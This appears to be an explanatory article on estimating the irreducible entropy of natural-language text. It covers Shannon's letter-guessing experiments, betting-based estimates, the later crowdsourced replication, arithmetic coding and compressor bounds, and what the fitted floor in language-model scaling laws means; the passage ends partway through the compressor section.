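# Estimates of the irreducible entropy of natural language text

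## What it means for text to have an entropy floor

Written language is partly predictable. A reader of English expects a u after a q and can often finish somebody else's sentence, but can't reconstruct a novel from its first page. The entropy rate measures the unpredictability that remains. It is the average uncertainty per symbol for an ideal predictor that knows the statistics of the source and all the preceding text. Claude Shannon defined it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory.

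The entropy rate now matters beyond linguistics because large language models learn by predicting text. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its builders score it on how much probability it gave to what actually came next, and a lower score means better prediction. If text has an entropy floor, no amount of computing can bring the average score below it. Some forecasts of AI progress depend on how far a model's score is above the floor, and published estimates of the floor disagree.

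### From surprisal to the entropy rate

Suppose a source emits a symbol x with probability p(x). The surprisal of x is −log₂ p(x): 1 bit for a symbol with probability 1/2, 2 bits for one with probability 1/4, nothing for a certainty. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each symbol weighted by its probability:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Shannon proved that only this formula, up to the choice of unit, meets three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. The measure must vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and add up correctly when one choice is split into two successive ones. His theory did not depend on this proof, and he wrote that the real justification for his definitions would lie in their implications.

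Suppose a toy source produces text from three letters, A, B and C. At each step it repeats the previous letter with probability 1/2 and switches to each of the other two with probability 1/4. The three letters are equally common overall, so without seeing the preceding text, the uncertainty about a letter is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Knowing the previous letter reduces this to 1.5 bits, because the surprisal is 1 bit half the time and 2 bits the other half. This average is a conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next symbol given the ones before it. Looking further back doesn't reduce it, because each letter depends only on the one before it, so the source's entropy rate is 1.5 bits per letter.

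In English, each letter depends on much more of the preceding text. Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), calculated the first few conditional entropies from published letter counts. With 26 equally likely letters, the uncertainty would be 4.70 bits per letter. Using real letter frequencies lowers it to 4.14, knowing the preceding letter lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the preceding two lowers it to about 3.3. His tables stopped at three-letter combinations, but he had already proved that the conditional entropy never rises as the context grows. The entropy rate is the limit it approaches as the context becomes infinitely long.

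Dividing the entropy of a block of N symbols by N gives the same limit as N grows. This average converges more slowly because it includes the early positions in the block, where there is little context for predicting the next symbol. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write a language model's training loss as this kind of average over positions in its window of text. Even a perfect model would therefore have a loss somewhat above the conditional entropy at the window's full length.

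The entropy rate also determines roughly how many typical texts there are of a given length. A source with entropy rate H has about 2^(HN) typical sequences of length N. If English carries about one bit per character, as Shannon estimated in 1951, there are around 2^1000 plausible passages of 1,000 characters, out of some 2^4755 possible strings of letters and spaces. A few researchers doubt that the limit for real language is above zero. Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016) point out in *Upper Bound of Entropy Rate Revisited* that even if the rate were zero, the number of possible texts would still grow with length, only more slowly than exponentially.

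### Why every predictor's score is an upper bound

A predictor of real text does not have the true probabilities p. It has its own, q. Its average surprisal on text from the source is the cross-entropy, which machine-learning researchers usually call the loss:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

A model of the toy source might correctly give a repeat the highest probability but set it too low, at 0.4, with 0.3 for each switch. Its loss is then 1.322 bits on a repeat and 1.737 bits on a switch. Repeats and switches each occur half the time, so the cross-entropy is 1.529 bits, which is 0.029 bits above the entropy.

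To see where the excess comes from in general, add and subtract log p inside the sum:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the source to the model, so cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL divergence. The divergence is never negative. Since ln z ≤ z − 1 for any positive z, setting z = q/p gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q and p agree.

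A model's loss rises above the entropy floor whether its predictions are too uncertain or too confident. A model of the toy source that ignores the previous letter scores 1.585 bits, which is 0.085 above the floor. A model that assigns probability 0.98 to a repeat and 0.01 to each of the other letters scores 3.34 bits, about twice the loss from guessing uniformly. A model that assigns probability zero to a letter that then appears has an infinite loss.

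For text with a long memory, a predictor that uses the n preceding symbols cannot, on average, score below the conditional entropy of the next symbol given those n, and this conditional entropy is never below the entropy rate. The average score of any predictor, whether a person, a file compressor or a neural network, is therefore an upper bound on the entropy rate, and a better predictor gives a tighter bound.

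The identity gives no lower bound. For the toy source, we can split 1.529 into 1.5 of entropy and 0.029 of error because we know the source's probabilities. Nobody knows the probabilities for English, so a model's loss alone does not show how much a better model could reduce it.

### Estimating from one sample of real text

Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, applied the inequality by building a model, adding up its surprisals over a long sample of text, and dividing by the number of characters. Their vocabulary of 293,181 spellings lacked most rare names, so they added an "unknown" token that could produce any string, which kept every text's probability above zero.

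They also insisted that the model's builders know nothing about the test sample. Otherwise, someone could build a model that assigns probability one to that sample and zero to everything else, and report an entropy of zero. Even restricting the model's alphabet to characters that occur in the sample would lower the estimate and invalidate the bound.

A single text can stand in for the whole source only if the source is stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that the source's probabilities do not change with position in the text. Ergodic means that any single text, if long enough, shows the statistics of the whole source. Under these assumptions, the surprisal per symbol of one long text converges to the entropy rate, by the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem. In a short text, surprisal per symbol can differ from the entropy rate. For example, if the toy source produces AAAAA, each letter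 after the first has a surprisal of only 1 bit under the true probabilities, well below the entropy rate of 1.5 bits.

Real text meets these conditions only approximately. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) state in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* that natural language is not stationary, because the probability of a word can depend on events arbitrarily far back and on the time of writing.

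Ergodicity fails in a way Shannon had already described. In what he called a mixed source, chance picks one of several component sources at the start, and all the text then comes from that component. A library is similar, since a poem tends to remain a poem. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) lists estimated floors for one language model, OLMo, of 1.20 bits per character on poetry and 0.69 on Wikipedia. If those figures were right, an endless poem would converge to 1.20 and an endless encyclopedia to 0.69, and no single text would converge to the average. Any figure for the entropy of English therefore applies to a particular collection of English text.

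### Bits, nats, characters, bytes and tokens

Estimates of the floor use several units. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and natural logarithms give nats; one nat is 1.443 bits. Estimates are harder to compare when they measure entropy over different units of text. Those from human experiments and compressors are per character, while those from language models are usually per token. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of a word, produced by a program called a tokenizer. Some papers use bytes, the units of computer storage. A character of plain English takes one byte, so per-byte and per-character figures nearly agree for English, but a Chinese character usually takes three bytes.

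The conversion is

bits per character = nats per token / (0.693 × characters per token)

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) reports a measured average of 4.79 characters per token for OLMo 2 on C4, a large collection of web pages. At that ratio, a floor of 2.40 nats per token is 2.40 / (0.693 × 4.79) = 0.72 bits per character, which matches the value that *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* gives for OLMo on C4.

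The same list of values shows how per-token figures can mislead. On C4, the estimated floor is 2.70 nats per token for the model DCLM and 2.48 for the model Qwen, which makes the text seem less predictable for DCLM. Per character, the order reverses, with 0.71 bits for DCLM and 0.84 for Qwen. These figures imply that DCLM's tokens average about 5.5 characters and Qwen's about 4.3, and a longer token contains more text to predict.

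Entropy per character also depends on which characters are counted and on the script. Shannon noted that counting the space as a 27th letter multiplies the long-context entropy of English by about 0.818, because spaces add to the character count but are almost fully predictable. Script has a larger effect. Takahira and colleagues compressed the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily* to 4.93 bits per character in Chinese script and 1.85 in pinyin, its transcription into Latin letters. The pinyin version has 2.4 times as many characters, so the two compressed files are within 10% of each other in size.

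### Three meanings of "irreducible"

Much of the recent evidence about the floor comes from training many language models of different sizes and extending the trend. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and its training tokens are the tokens of text it is trained on. The compute used in a training run is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For example, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), a study of models that write software, used 117 training runs, each with 0.2 to 3.2 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion training tokens.

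As parameters, data or compute grow, loss falls along a smooth curve. A formula fitted to that curve is a scaling law. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used the form

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

where x is model size, data or compute. They called the constant L∞ the irreducible loss and the remainder, which shrinks with scale, the reducible loss. Later papers often write the constant as E. Unfortunately "irreducible" is also the usual word for two other things, and an argument can slide from one to another without anybody noticing.

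The uncertainty in a text source, called its entropy, sets a floor on the loss of any model that predicts the text. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) illustrates this with an omniscient predictor, which has the true probabilities and still has a loss above zero. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the same floor as the Bayes-optimal loss, the loss of the best possible predictor given its input.

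"Irreducible" can also describe the limit of one kind of model. A predictor of the toy source that doesn't use the previous letter stays at 1.585 bits however much data it gets, although the source's entropy rate is 1.5. Real models have such limits too, if only because they use a finite window of text. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore treat a trained model's loss at a given context length as an upper bound on the conditional entropy, expecting equality only with unlimited data and a sufficiently capable class of models.

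The fitted constant is a third quantity, chosen to make a curve pass close to some measured points. According to *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026), Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted the constant in their 2022 Chinchilla scaling law as the entropy of natural text. This interpretation assumes that a transformer (the neural-network design behind most large language models) could reproduce the distribution of the data exactly with unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute. Henighan and colleagues stated this assumption for their own constant. Otherwise, even a perfectly fitted constant would include loss caused by the transformer's limitations as well as the entropy of the source.

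Unlike a measured loss, a fitted constant also does not bound the true entropy. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model in its comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, achieved 0.638 with the same 512-byte context settings. The measured 0.638 is an upper bound, apart from sampling error and any test text that leaked into training, but the true value could be above or below 0.593.

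Constants can appear in fitted curves even where no uncertainty exists. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that compress and then rebuild the internal signals of a language model. A large enough autoencoder can rebuild its input perfectly, so the researchers expected no irreducible term. But their curves fitted substantially worse without one, and they could not fully explain why.

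The software study, *Scaling Laws for Code*, instead defends a floor near zero. It fitted two equations to the same 117 runs and got floors of 0.2193 and 0.0000008. The paper observes that a given sequence of 4,095 tokens will hardly ever occur twice in a training corpus, so each long context there has a single continuation and the entropy computed from corpus counts is almost zero. This is true of a fixed corpus but not of the source that produced it, because a new program brings contexts that the counts have never recorded, and its next token can still be uncertain. A predictor built on those counts would score near zero on its own training text because it had already recorded the continuations. Brown and colleagues kept their test sample hidden to avoid this problem.

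## People guessing and betting on the next letter

The letter-count tables Shannon used only covered combinations of up to three letters, so he turned to people to study longer contexts. He argued in 1951 that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics, and uses it to correct a misprint or finish somebody's phrase. But speakers can't write down a probability for every possible next letter, which Shannon would have needed to calculate the average surprisal directly. He instead asked them to guess the next letter and counted their guesses.

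### The guessing game

The game uses 27 symbols: the 26 letters and the space, without capitals or punctuation. In the simplest version, a subject guesses the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, learns the correct letter, and then guesses the second with the first in view. In a typical run that Shannon printed, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly (69%). The mistakes clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more letters could plausibly come next.

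In a second form of the game, the subject keeps guessing until the answer is right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In a passage of 102 symbols, one subject got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses for only 8. Such scores were typical for a good subject guessing ordinary literary English. Scores were usually somewhat worse for newspapers, scientific writing and poetry.

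To measure the effect of context, Shannon drew 100 random 15-letter samples from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject guessed each sample letter by letter, which gave 100 results for each context length from 0 to 14 letters. A similar test gave 100 more results with 100 preceding letters known. The subject could consult a dictionary, a list of common words, and tables of letter, pair and triplet frequencies. For the two shortest contexts, the published figures come from the frequency tables alone. With no letters known, the best first guess is the space, which is right 18.2% of the time, and the best second guess is E.

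Shannon does not name the subject in his paper, but he thanks Mary E. Shannon for help with the experimental work. Moradi, Grzymala-Busse and Roberts (1998) write in *Entropy of English text* that the only subject was Shannon's wife.

Some of the results, with the bounds that Shannon calculated from them, were:

| Letters already known | Right on first guess | Lower bound (bits per character) | Upper bound (bits per character) |
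|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 3 | 47% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 48% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 66% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The bounds generally fall as the context gets longer, but not steadily. Shannon proved that for an ideal guesser, neither bound can rise with more context. In the data, the upper bound rises from 2.2 to 2.8 bits when a sixth letter becomes known, then drops to 1.8 with the seventh. With only 100 results per context length, errors of half a bit are evidently possible, and the figures for 100 letters come from a sample of the same size.

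Shannon also ran the game backwards, with the subject guessing the letter that came before the known ones. The uncertainty about a letter given its neighbours is the same in both directions, which follows from the definition of conditional entropy. People find the backward task much harder, but on two samples of 101 letters, the subject got 66 first guesses right going backwards and 70 going forwards.

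### From guess counts to an upper bound

Suppose someone replaces each letter of a passage with the number of guesses the subject needed to get it right, so that the text becomes 1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 2 and so on. To show that the text can be recovered from these numbers, Shannon imagined an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same situation. Given the number 5, the twin makes five guesses, and the fifth is the right letter. The twin adds it to the known text and goes on to the next number. Since the letters and the numbers can each be recovered from the other, they have the same entropy.

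The numbers are easier to handle because most of them are 1. Let qᵢ be the fraction of letters that the subject finds on guess i. If each guess number were independent of everything before it, the entropy per letter would be

−Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

In reality, the guess numbers depend on the text so far. For example, letters are harder to guess at the start of a word. This dependence can only reduce the entropy, so the formula gives an upper bound on the uncertainty at that context length.

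Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* reprints the counts for 100 letters of context. The subject found 80 letters on the first guess, 7 on the second, none on the third, 3 on the fourth, 4 on the fifth and 2 on the sixth. The other four letters took 7, 9, 12 and 14 guesses. The first guesses contribute −0.80 log₂ 0.80 = 0.258 bits and the second guesses 0.269. The fourth, fifth and sixth add 0.152, 0.186 and 0.113, and the other four letters together add 0.266, for a total of 1.24 bits per character.

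This argument works even if the subject guesses poorly. A poor guesser produces larger and more scattered numbers, which raises the bound, but the twin can still decode them. The twin doesn't need to exist, since a fixed list of guesses for every possible context could be used to decode the numbers instead. The subject does need to be consistent, because a twin couldn't reproduce the guesses of someone who would guess differently on another day.

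### The lower bound and its ideal guesser

The same counts can give a lower bound, but only if the subject always guesses letters in order of their true probability. Then, at each position, each letter guessed is at least as likely as the next. The observed fractions qᵢ average these probabilities over many positions, so they don't show which positions, if any, were nearly certain and which were hard to predict.

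Shannon asked how small the entropy could be, given that average. The extreme case is a text in which every position offers some number of equally likely letters and rules out all the rest. Picture the qᵢ as a staircase going down from left to right, and cut it horizontally into flat slabs. The slab that is i letters wide contains a total probability of i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁). A choice among i equally likely letters has an entropy of log₂ i, so the smallest possible entropy is

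Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i

The raw counts for 100 letters don't form a descending staircase, because no letter was guessed correctly on the third try and three were on the fourth. Putting these counts into the formula gives 0.65 bits, but some of the slabs have negative size. Shannon fixed this by averaging the small counts in groups. He described his grouping only for another context length, but for this one, averaging guesses 3 to 6 (2.25% each) and guesses 7 to 14 (0.5% each) is enough.

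The slabs then correspond to a text in which 73% of letters are certain, 9.5% are an even choice between two candidates, 10.5% among six, and 7% among fourteen. The entropy of that text is 0.095 × 1 + 0.105 × 2.585 + 0.07 × 3.807 = 0.63 bits per character. The upper bound from the same smoothed counts is 1.32. These round to the 0.6 and 1.3 that Shannon published.

The choice of smoothing matters at this sample size. Mahoney averaged the counts differently and got lower and upper bounds of 0.68 and 1.43, so the upper bound from one set of 100 guesses can range from 1.24 to 1.43 depending on how the analyst treats 13 letters.

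A bad guesser can make the lower bound wrong. If a text repeats AB forever, its entropy rate is zero. A guesser who always says A first needs one guess for half the letters and two for the other half. The upper bound is then 1 bit, which is valid but far too high. The lower bound is 2 × 0.5 × log₂ 2, also 1 bit, which is wrong because it counts the guesser's ignorance as uncertainty in the text.

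Shannon knew that the proof covered only ideal prediction. He argued from rough calculations that the error would not matter for English: real letters are never a choice among exactly equal candidates, so the true value is some way above the lower bound, and this slack more than makes up for imperfect guessing. Moradi and colleagues cite a later analysis by Maixner that supports him in practice. For the bound to fail, the subject would have to predict exceptionally badly, in a quite unusual type of language. (ABABAB would qualify.)

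Even with an ideal guesser, though, 0.6 would not be a lower bound on the entropy rate of English. It bounds the uncertainty that remains after 100 letters of context, and a longer context may reduce that uncertainty. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) likewise note in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that the figure is a lower bound on an upper bound. The entropy rate could therefore be below 0.6, or even zero. Dębowski (2018), in *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages*, recounts that Wolfgang Hilberg concluded it was zero in 1990 after redrawing the same plot on logarithmic axes.

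### Narrowing the range

A gap of 0.7 bits is wide for a quantity of about 1 bit. Mahoney tried to find where in the gap the true value was likely to be by having a computer play the game. He used a neural-network compression program that assigned a probability to each possible next character based on the previous five. The program's average surprisal can be calculated exactly from these probabilities. Ranking the characters by probability gives the number of guesses the program would have needed, and those numbers give the two bounds. The surprisal's position between the bounds can then be expressed as a fraction, with 0 at the lower bound and 1 at the upper.

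On the first 10,000 characters of Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the fraction was 0.91. It fell to 0.72 at 100,000 characters and to 0.63 for the whole novel, as the program learned from more text. On *Alice in Wonderland*, the fraction similarly fell as the program was given more context, from 0.86 with one character to 0.66 with five. Mahoney suggested that better predictors vary more in their confidence, because they are nearly certain inside words but unsure at the beginnings, and that this brings them closer to the pattern assumed in the lower bound.

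People know words and grammar, which the program did not, so he assumed their fraction was below 0.6. Applying that fraction to the raw counts gives 1.0 bits per character or less. He reports 1.1 for his smoothed counts, although the calculation gives a value closer to 1.13.

The assumption of 0.6 is the weak step, since no run of the program produced a fraction that low. On *Alice in Wonderland*, the fraction had stopped falling, at 0.657 with four characters of context and 0.660 with five. The simulation also does not address sampling error in the 100 human guesses to which the fraction is applied.

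In *Entropy of natural languages*, Levitin and Reingold (1994) refined the guessing method and treated the lower bound as a linear programming problem, which means minimizing a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. The problem is linear because the entropy of a mixture of flat slabs is a weighted sum of the logarithms of their sizes, and the requirement that the slabs reproduce the observed guess counts is linear too. They applied the method to printed Hebrew with 1,000 independent samples, ten times as many as the English experiment had for each context length.

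### Betting instead of guessing

No amount of data closes the gap between the two bounds, because guess numbers don't record how confident the guesser was. For example, every letter in one text might have a 75% favourite and a 25% alternative, while in another text half the letters are certain and half are a fair toss-up between two. An ideal guesser is right first time on 75% of letters in both texts and needs two guesses for the rest, so both texts have the same bounds of 0.50 and 0.81 bits per letter. But the first text has an entropy of 0.81 bits per letter and the second has 0.50.

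In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978), Thomas Cover and R. C. King had people bet on the next letter to measure the confidence that guesses alone don't show. The gambler starts with some capital, say one dollar, and divides all of it among the 27 symbols. The money on the correct symbol pays 27-for-1, the rest is lost, and the gambler divides the proceeds again for the next letter.

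Under these rules, money grows fastest in the long run if the gambler bets on each letter in proportion to its probability, with 60% of the capital on a letter that has a 60% chance. A gambler who puts everything on the favourite will eventually be wrong and lose everything. Gamblers therefore have a reason to bet according to their honest probability estimates, so good bets can be read as those estimates.

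The step from money to entropy is short, and Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, set it out. Let b be the product of the fractions that the gambler placed on the letters that actually came up. After n letters, a starting dollar has become

Sₙ = 27ⁿ × b

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives

log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ = −(1/n) log₂ b

The right-hand side is the gambler's average surprisal, which is the same cross-entropy used to score language models. A gambler who spreads the capital evenly across the 27 symbols gets it back at each step, so the estimate stays at log₂ 27 = 4.755 bits. A gambler who always bets half the capital on the correct letter multiplies the capital by 13.5 at each step, which gives an estimate of 1 bit.

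As with any predictor, the expected estimate is never below the entropy rate. If English is ergodic and the gambler bets the true conditional probabilities, the estimate also converges to the entropy rate as the text gets longer. In the example of the two texts, an ideal gambler would get 0.81 bits for one and 0.50 for the other, while an ideal guesser would get the same interval for both.

Cover and King had 12 people bet on 75 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, the book Shannon used in 1951. Ren and colleagues report that the estimates for individuals ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Two subjects also bet on 220 letters from *Contact: The First Four Minutes*, a popular psychology book, and their estimates were 1.26 and 1.30.

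*Elements of Information Theory* gives 1.34 bits per letter as the result of the 12-person experiment, based on the average of the players' final capital. This is close to the best player's score of 1.29. Over 75 letters, a gambler at 1.29 bits ends up about 60 trillion times richer than one at 1.90, so the average is mostly the winner's money divided by 12. Dividing by 12 raises the estimate by log₂ 12 / 75, or 0.05 bits per letter, from 1.29 to 1.34. Unlike the best player's score, the pooled figure doesn't depend on knowing who would win, because anyone could have split a dollar among the 12 gamblers before the text appeared.

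Combining the bets themselves into a committee's bet does better still, at 1.25 bits according to Dębowski. If a committee bets the average of its members' fractions on each letter, its score can't be worse than the average of their scores, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The committee can even beat its best member when different members do well on different letters, but this isn't guaranteed. *On the entropy of the Malay language* (1981) repeated the gambling experiment in Malay and also found that a committee can outdo individual subjects.

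The estimate is guaranteed to converge only as the text grows without limit, and 75 letters is about one line of a book. At 1.34 bits per letter, the passage contains about 100 bits, so one surprising letter that added 8 bits would raise the estimate by about 0.1 bits per letter. The experiment tested 12 subjects on the same passage, so it measures differences among people quite well but provides little evidence of how the result would change on another page.

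People are also imperfectly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities don't match how often things happen. Mahoney notes that people tend to give unlikely events too much probability, a tendency to which he also attributes the popularity of lotteries and insurance. In the betting game, it inflates the entropy estimate. Suppose a letter is 98% certain and a cautious gambler puts only 90% of the money on it, spreading the other 10% over the alternatives in the right proportions. This adds an average of 0.07 bits to the estimate for each such letter, and most letters in English are nearly certain. Guess counts don't have this problem because a guesser only has to rank the letters correctly by likelihood.

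Betting is also slow. Cover and King's subjects, students and professors at Stanford, each took about five hours to bet on 75 letters. When Ren and colleagues tried the method with paid online workers, most quit before the end, and the researchers returned to the guessing method.

### Other guessers, other books

Repeating the guessing game with different people produced noticeably different estimates. In 1968, Jamison and Jamison tested two subjects with 100 letters of context, which gave upper bounds of 1.63 and 1.67 bits, according to Ren and colleagues.

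Moradi and colleagues measured this variation using 100 passages from each of four books: a romance novel, an engineering textbook, a children's book and a collection of federal aviation manuals. Eight educated subjects saw the first 31 letters of each passage and guessed the next one. The upper bounds on entropy from individual subjects' guesses ranged from 1.62 to 2.28 bits per character on the engineering textbook alone. The highest across all four books was 3.00.

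The textbook gave the lowest value for seven of the eight subjects, which doesn't fit the earlier remark that scientific writing is harder to guess. Perhaps a textbook that repeats the same technical phrases is easier to guess than other scientific prose. A figure from one reader and one biography could easily have been several tenths of a bit different with another reader or book.

The experiments also disagree about whether people make use of long contexts. In another test, Moradi and colleagues had one subject guess 64-letter passages of the novel letter by letter, and another do the same for the textbook. Neither subject improved after about 31 known letters. Burton and Licklider had reached a similar conclusion in 1955, using ten novels and contexts of up to roughly 10,000 letters. But they also had only 100 results for each context length, and the bounds in the table above fluctuate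 by half a bit at that sample size, so they could not have detected a modest gain from longer contexts.

### The Mechanical Turk replication

Ren and colleagues enlarged the sample by running the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They collected 172,954 letter predictions from 683 people in the United States, Canada, Great Britain and Australia. Earlier experiments had used at most 12 people and a few thousand predictions. The text was 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, averaging about 151 characters each and reduced to the usual 27 symbols.

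Each session began at the start of a sentence and continued letter by letter. To keep people from tiring, the researchers capped the total number of guesses at the number of characters in the sentence. Only someone who guessed every character correctly the first time could finish, and most sessions ended partway through. There were still almost 2,000 predictions at each position up to the 70th letter. The number of predictions fell quickly after that, and the researchers left the later positions out of their estimates.

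First-guess accuracy rose more or less steadily with context, to nearly 80% at 100 letters. This agrees with the 1951 result and is evidence against the claim that people stop improving at about 32 letters. The last part of the rise is less certain, because a session continues past the 70th letter only if the player has guesses left, so good players and easy sentences make up a growing share of the data at later positions.

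At the 70th letter the upper bound was 1.407 bits per character, the lowest value that the full data gave directly. To estimate the value for unlimited context, Ren and colleagues fitted a curve to the bounds,

Fₙ = A n^(β−1) + h

where Fₙ is the bound at position n, A and β set the size and speed of the decline, and h is the level that remains as n goes to infinity. The fit gave h = 1.393. A second equation gave 1.353. They rejected a third because its limit, 1.573, was higher than the bound they had already measured at 70 letters.

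The researchers also estimated how much the results of smaller experiments would vary by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the sessions and refitting the curve to each. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 1.12 to 1.47 bits with 100 sessions, and from 1.38 to 1.44 with 1,000.

Estimates from small samples were also biased downward, by about 0.07 bits at 100 sessions, because rare letters that take many guesses often don't appear in them. The 1951 figure of 1.3 probably has a similar bias and more random error, since it is based on 100 guesses at a single context length, while each of these subsets contained 100 sessions covering dozens of positions.

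The main estimate is 1.22 bits per character, lower than the 1.393 that the same curve gave for the full data. Ren and colleagues got it by discarding sessions that ended before the 70th letter, ranking the rest by average number of guesses per letter, and fitting the curve to the 1,000 with the fewest. This filtering is partly justified, because the entropy rate concerns the best possible prediction, and an online worker may be distracted or may not speak English well.

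But a session can also have a low guess count because the sentence was easy or the player was lucky. Even if all 683 people had been equally skilled, keeping roughly the better half of the sessions would have lowered the estimate. The researchers also couldn't stop anyone from looking up the sentence online, and a session with a copied answer would have ranked near the top. It would have been safer to pick out skilled players on one set of sentences and score them on another.

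So 1.22 isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound. The unfiltered figure of about 1.4 is more defensible as one, and it measures how well ordinary online workers predict newspaper sentences from up to 70 letters of context. Ren and colleagues add that their data don't rule out an entropy rate of zero, because a curve without the constant h also fits reasonably well over such a short range.

All of these experiments used text stripped of punctuation, capitals and digits. Entropy per character depends on the set of characters, so a score on ordinary text cannot be compared directly with the 1.3 bits from the guessing game. On text reduced to the same 27 symbols, machine predictors have since scored fewer bits per character than the best human results.

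## Upper bounds from compressors and language models

A computer program can assign a probability to each of a million letters in minutes or hours, while Cover and King's gamblers, at their pace, would need more than seven years of continuous betting. The program's average surprisal, like any other predictor's, is an upper bound on the entropy rate. Many of these bounds come from work on file compression. Prediction and compression are the same task, because a good predictor can be used to store text in few bits, and the size of the stored file measures the predictor's cross-entropy.

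### Turning predictions into a compressed file

Arithmetic coding, which Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco developed in the 1970s, turns a model's probabilities into a compressed file. It gives every possible text an interval between 0 and 1, with a width equal to the text's probability. The compressed file is a binary number that identifies this interval. A more likely text has a wider interval, which takes fewer binary digits to identify.

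The toy source from the first section repeats the previous letter with probability 1/2 and switches to each of the other two with probability 1/4. If the last letter was A and the next three are AAB, the encoder first divides the range from 0 to 1 according to the probabilities of the first letter, so A gets 0 to 0.5, B gets 0.5 to 0.75, and C gets 0.75 to 1. The first letter is A, so the encoder keeps 0 to 0.5 and divides it in the same proportions. The second A narrows the range to 0 to 0.25. The third letter, B, narrows it to 0.125 to 0.1875.

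The numbers in this last interval are exactly those whose binary expansion begins 0.0010, so the encoder writes 0010. The decoder has the same model and the message length, three letters. It repeats the divisions, finds the number in A's share, then in A's share of that, then in B's share of that, and recovers AAB.

The width of the final interval is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16, and the code takes −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits, which is also the sum of the three surprisals, 1 + 1 + 2. The poorer model from the first section, which gives a repeat probability 0.4 and each switch probability 0.3, ends with a narrower interval, from 0.064 to 0.112. Its total surprisal is 4.38 bits, and the shortest code that fits inside the interval, 000101, is 6 bits long.

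Rounding to whole bits accounts for the difference between 4.38 and 6. It adds less than two bits to a text of any length, so it is negligible for a book. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues note in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that the limited precision of computer arithmetic also adds a negligible amount. Researchers therefore often skip the coding and add up the surprisals.

A compressor that doesn't use explicit probabilities also gives an upper bound, because no decodable code can average fewer bits than the entropy. Delétang and colleagues turned such compressors into predictors. If appending a character made the compressed file k bits longer, they gave that character a probability proportional to 2^(−k). They used this method to generate text, images and sound with the file compressor gzip.

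### From the Brown Corpus to Shannon's own book

In 1992, Brown and colleagues applied a computer model to far more text than any human experiment had covered. They tested it on the Brown Corpus (named after Brown University), which contains 5.96 million characters in 500 samples of American prose printed in 1961. The model had to predict all 95 printable characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation.

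The model was a word trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Its probabilities came from 583 million words of other text, including news reports, encyclopedias, Canadian parliamentary debates, and office correspondence from IBM and the oil company Amoco. Separate parts of the model predicted the spelling of unknown words, the capitals, and the spacing.

Brown and colleagues' trigram model had a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits per character. Predicting the words accounted for 1.61 bits, spelling for 0.08, capitals for 0.04 and spacing for 0.02. The standard Unix program *compress* used 4.43 bits per character on the same text. People had achieved figures below 1.75 in guessing and gambling experiments, and Brown and colleagues thought that people probably predicted English better than their model. They wrote that, linguistically, the trigram idea "seems almost moronic",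 and they proposed the corpus as a standard test so that others could try to improve on their result.

Four years later, Teahan and Cleary, in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, argued that the gap between machines and people was smaller than such comparisons suggested. PPM (prediction by partial matching) counts how often each character has followed the preceding few characters. After "thei", for example, the next character has usually been r. PPM blends the counts for long contexts with those for shorter ones, which are less specific but have more data.

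Most published PPM scores, at around 2.4 bits per character, came from programs that started with no counts and had to predict text in the full computer character set. The human subjects had spent a lifetime reading and had only 27 symbols to choose from. Teahan and Cleary removed both differences and used the same book as Shannon, *Jefferson the Virginian*. For training text, they scanned five more volumes about Jefferson that its author had since published.

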